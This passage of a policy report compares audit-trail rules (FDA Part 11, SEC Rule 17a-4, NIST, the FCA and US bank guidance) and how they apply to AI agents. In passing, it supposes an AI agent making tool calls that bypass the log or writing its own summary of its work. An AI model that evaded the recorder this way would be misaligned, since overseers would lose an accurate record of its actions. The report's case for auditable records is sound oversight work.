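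### Older American rules

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in effect since 1997, governs electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires from drug makers and other firms. Section 11.10(e) calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A correction must not hide the earlier value, and inspectors must be able to review and copy the trail.

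The rule requires the trail to be independent of the operator, so a laboratory technician can't write it up afterwards. A summary written by an AI agent that entered the test results would fail for the same reason. The rule already separates the recorder from the party under review in one industry, which AI laws mostly don't do.

In 2003, after complaints that broad readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology, the FDA announced that it would generally not enforce the audit-trail provision, though its other rules on reliable records stayed in force. It advised firms to base their decisions about audit trails on a documented risk assessment. Its 2018 guidance on data integrity added that staff who review a production record should review the changes in its audit trail at the same time, a provision the AI Act lacks.

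Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. From 1997, a firm that stored its required records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added the option of using ordinary storage with a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must record every modification and deletion, identify the person responsible where applicable, and let the firm re-create the original record.

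The SEC rule is easy to enforce because regulators do not have to show that anyone altered a record. In December 2016 FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that staff could have altered.

Even a protected archive is incomplete if some records never enter it. Between December 2021 and 2024, the SEC imposed over $2 billion in total penalties on more than 100 firms for failing to preserve business messages on personal phones and private apps. An AI agent would create a similar gap if it made a tool call that bypassed the recorder.

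| Rule | Is a trail a condition of use? | What the record holds | How long | Protection against change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Article 12 does not mention it |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, for records the FDA requires, with selective enforcement since 2003 | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | As long as the underlying record, which for a drug batch is usually at least a year past its expiry date | A secure trail that keeps earlier values visible |
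| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes, for the business records it lists | Ledgers, orders, business messages and others | Mostly three or six years | Write-once storage, or a trail that can restore the original |

The two American rules apply to activities, whatever technology is used, so they already cover some work by AI. If an AI agent at a brokerage emails a customer about an order, the firm has to keep the email as if an employee had written it. But Rule 17a-4 does not specifically list an agent's prompts and tool calls. A firm could probably comply by keeping every message, even if it discarded the records of the searches the agent ran to write them.

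### Guidance without binding force

#### US banks

SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on the risks of banks' models from 2011 until April 2026. It stated that "without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective", which is close to the principle behind audit trails. However, this documentation was meant to explain how a model worked and what its limits were to someone unfamiliar with it, not to record each decision.

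On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation says that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in regreport.info, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026).

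American Banker reports that the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's conventional fraud model can therefore be covered while the agent that decides how to handle the model's alerts is not. This seems backwards, since the agent is harder to predict and can move money. The bank's other legal duties still apply to the agent, but the bank has to work out for itself what record would satisfy them.

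#### The NIST framework

NIST's "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides the work into four functions: governing (assigning responsibility), mapping (working out the context and possible harms), measuring the risks and managing them. Under the framework, an organization should monitor a system in production, document risks to transparency and accountability, and track incidents and errors. A companion playbook lists audit logs as one suggested way to help people find the source of an error. The framework does not specify which fields a log should contain, how long to keep it or how to protect it.

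NIST's profile for generative AI is voluntary, but following it can help a company legally. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially follows the profile or a comparable framework. To use this defense, the company needs records good enough for an internal review to find the violation.

#### The FCA's examples

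The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, published examples of good and poor practice on October 19, 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision, its contacts with industry and its programs for testing AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that none of the 20 short case studies creates a new requirement. Firms have to apply the existing rules to AI in proportion to the risk.

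National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which led to gaps in auditability and documentation. Others accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign a product when the provider retired the underlying model. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, and warns that human review can create false comfort when it becomes a box-ticking exercise. An example would be a reviewer who approves a payment in six seconds from a screen that shows no addresses.

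The FCA also plans a "trusted framework" for AI agents in finance, with standards on identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. Those standards could help close the attribution gap in agents' tool calls. The FCA has not yet published details.

### Outcome-based rules and prescribed formats

The FCA takes an outcome-based approach, in which firms must achieve certain results but can choose how. A prescriptive rule instead tells firms what to record and how to store it. The AI Act combines the two approaches. It sets open-ended purposes for logging in most systems and a fixed list of what biometric systems must record.

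Supporters of outcome-based rules can point out that nobody knows in advance which events will matter. ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Formats also change. OpenTelemetry has already renamed the field for a model's provider, so a law that had copied the old name would now need amending.

The SEC's write-once rule kept the same format in force for 25 years, and brokers told the SEC that they often kept write-once copies only to satisfy the rule and worked from other systems. Those copies were well protected, but nobody in the firm used them or would have noticed if they were wrong. Power makes a similar complaint about organizations that produce paperwork for the auditor. Some in the industry worry that the FCA's examples will have a similar effect. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, passed on members'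 concerns that further clarification could "harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

Open-ended rules also have drawbacks. The EU specified the purposes of the log but had no finished standard to go with them, and it postponed the main deadline by 16 months. A small company may find it cheaper to follow a list of fields than to write and defend its own criteria. Inspectors also find it easier to check a list and to compare firms that followed the same one.

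It probably matters less which of the two styles a regulator chooses than whether an outsider can test compliance. The SEC's 2022 option does not prescribe any technology, but an examiner can pick a modified record and ask the firm to re-create the original. Article 12 has no comparable test, because "appropriate" traceability is open to interpretation until a court or a standard defines it. ETSI's TS 104 008 offers one way to address this problem by setting measurable requirements.

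A rule of this kind for payment agents could require the company to produce records for any payment in the past ten years within two working days. The records would be the search, the list version, the reply and the name of whoever approved the release, and the company would also have to prove that nobody had changed them since. An examiner would choose payments at random from the bank's list of payments. If the company's records failed for 5% of payments, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 36% of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss it only about 5%.

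Regulators have a better case for requiring set formats where records pass between organizations. A company, its bank and its model provider can each design their own log, but an auditor can combine the three only if they share an identifier for the job and express time in the same way. The ISO/IEC draft recommends a standard date format and a way to determine the time zone. A mandatory job identifier would be a useful addition, and would leave each organization free to change the rest of its log.
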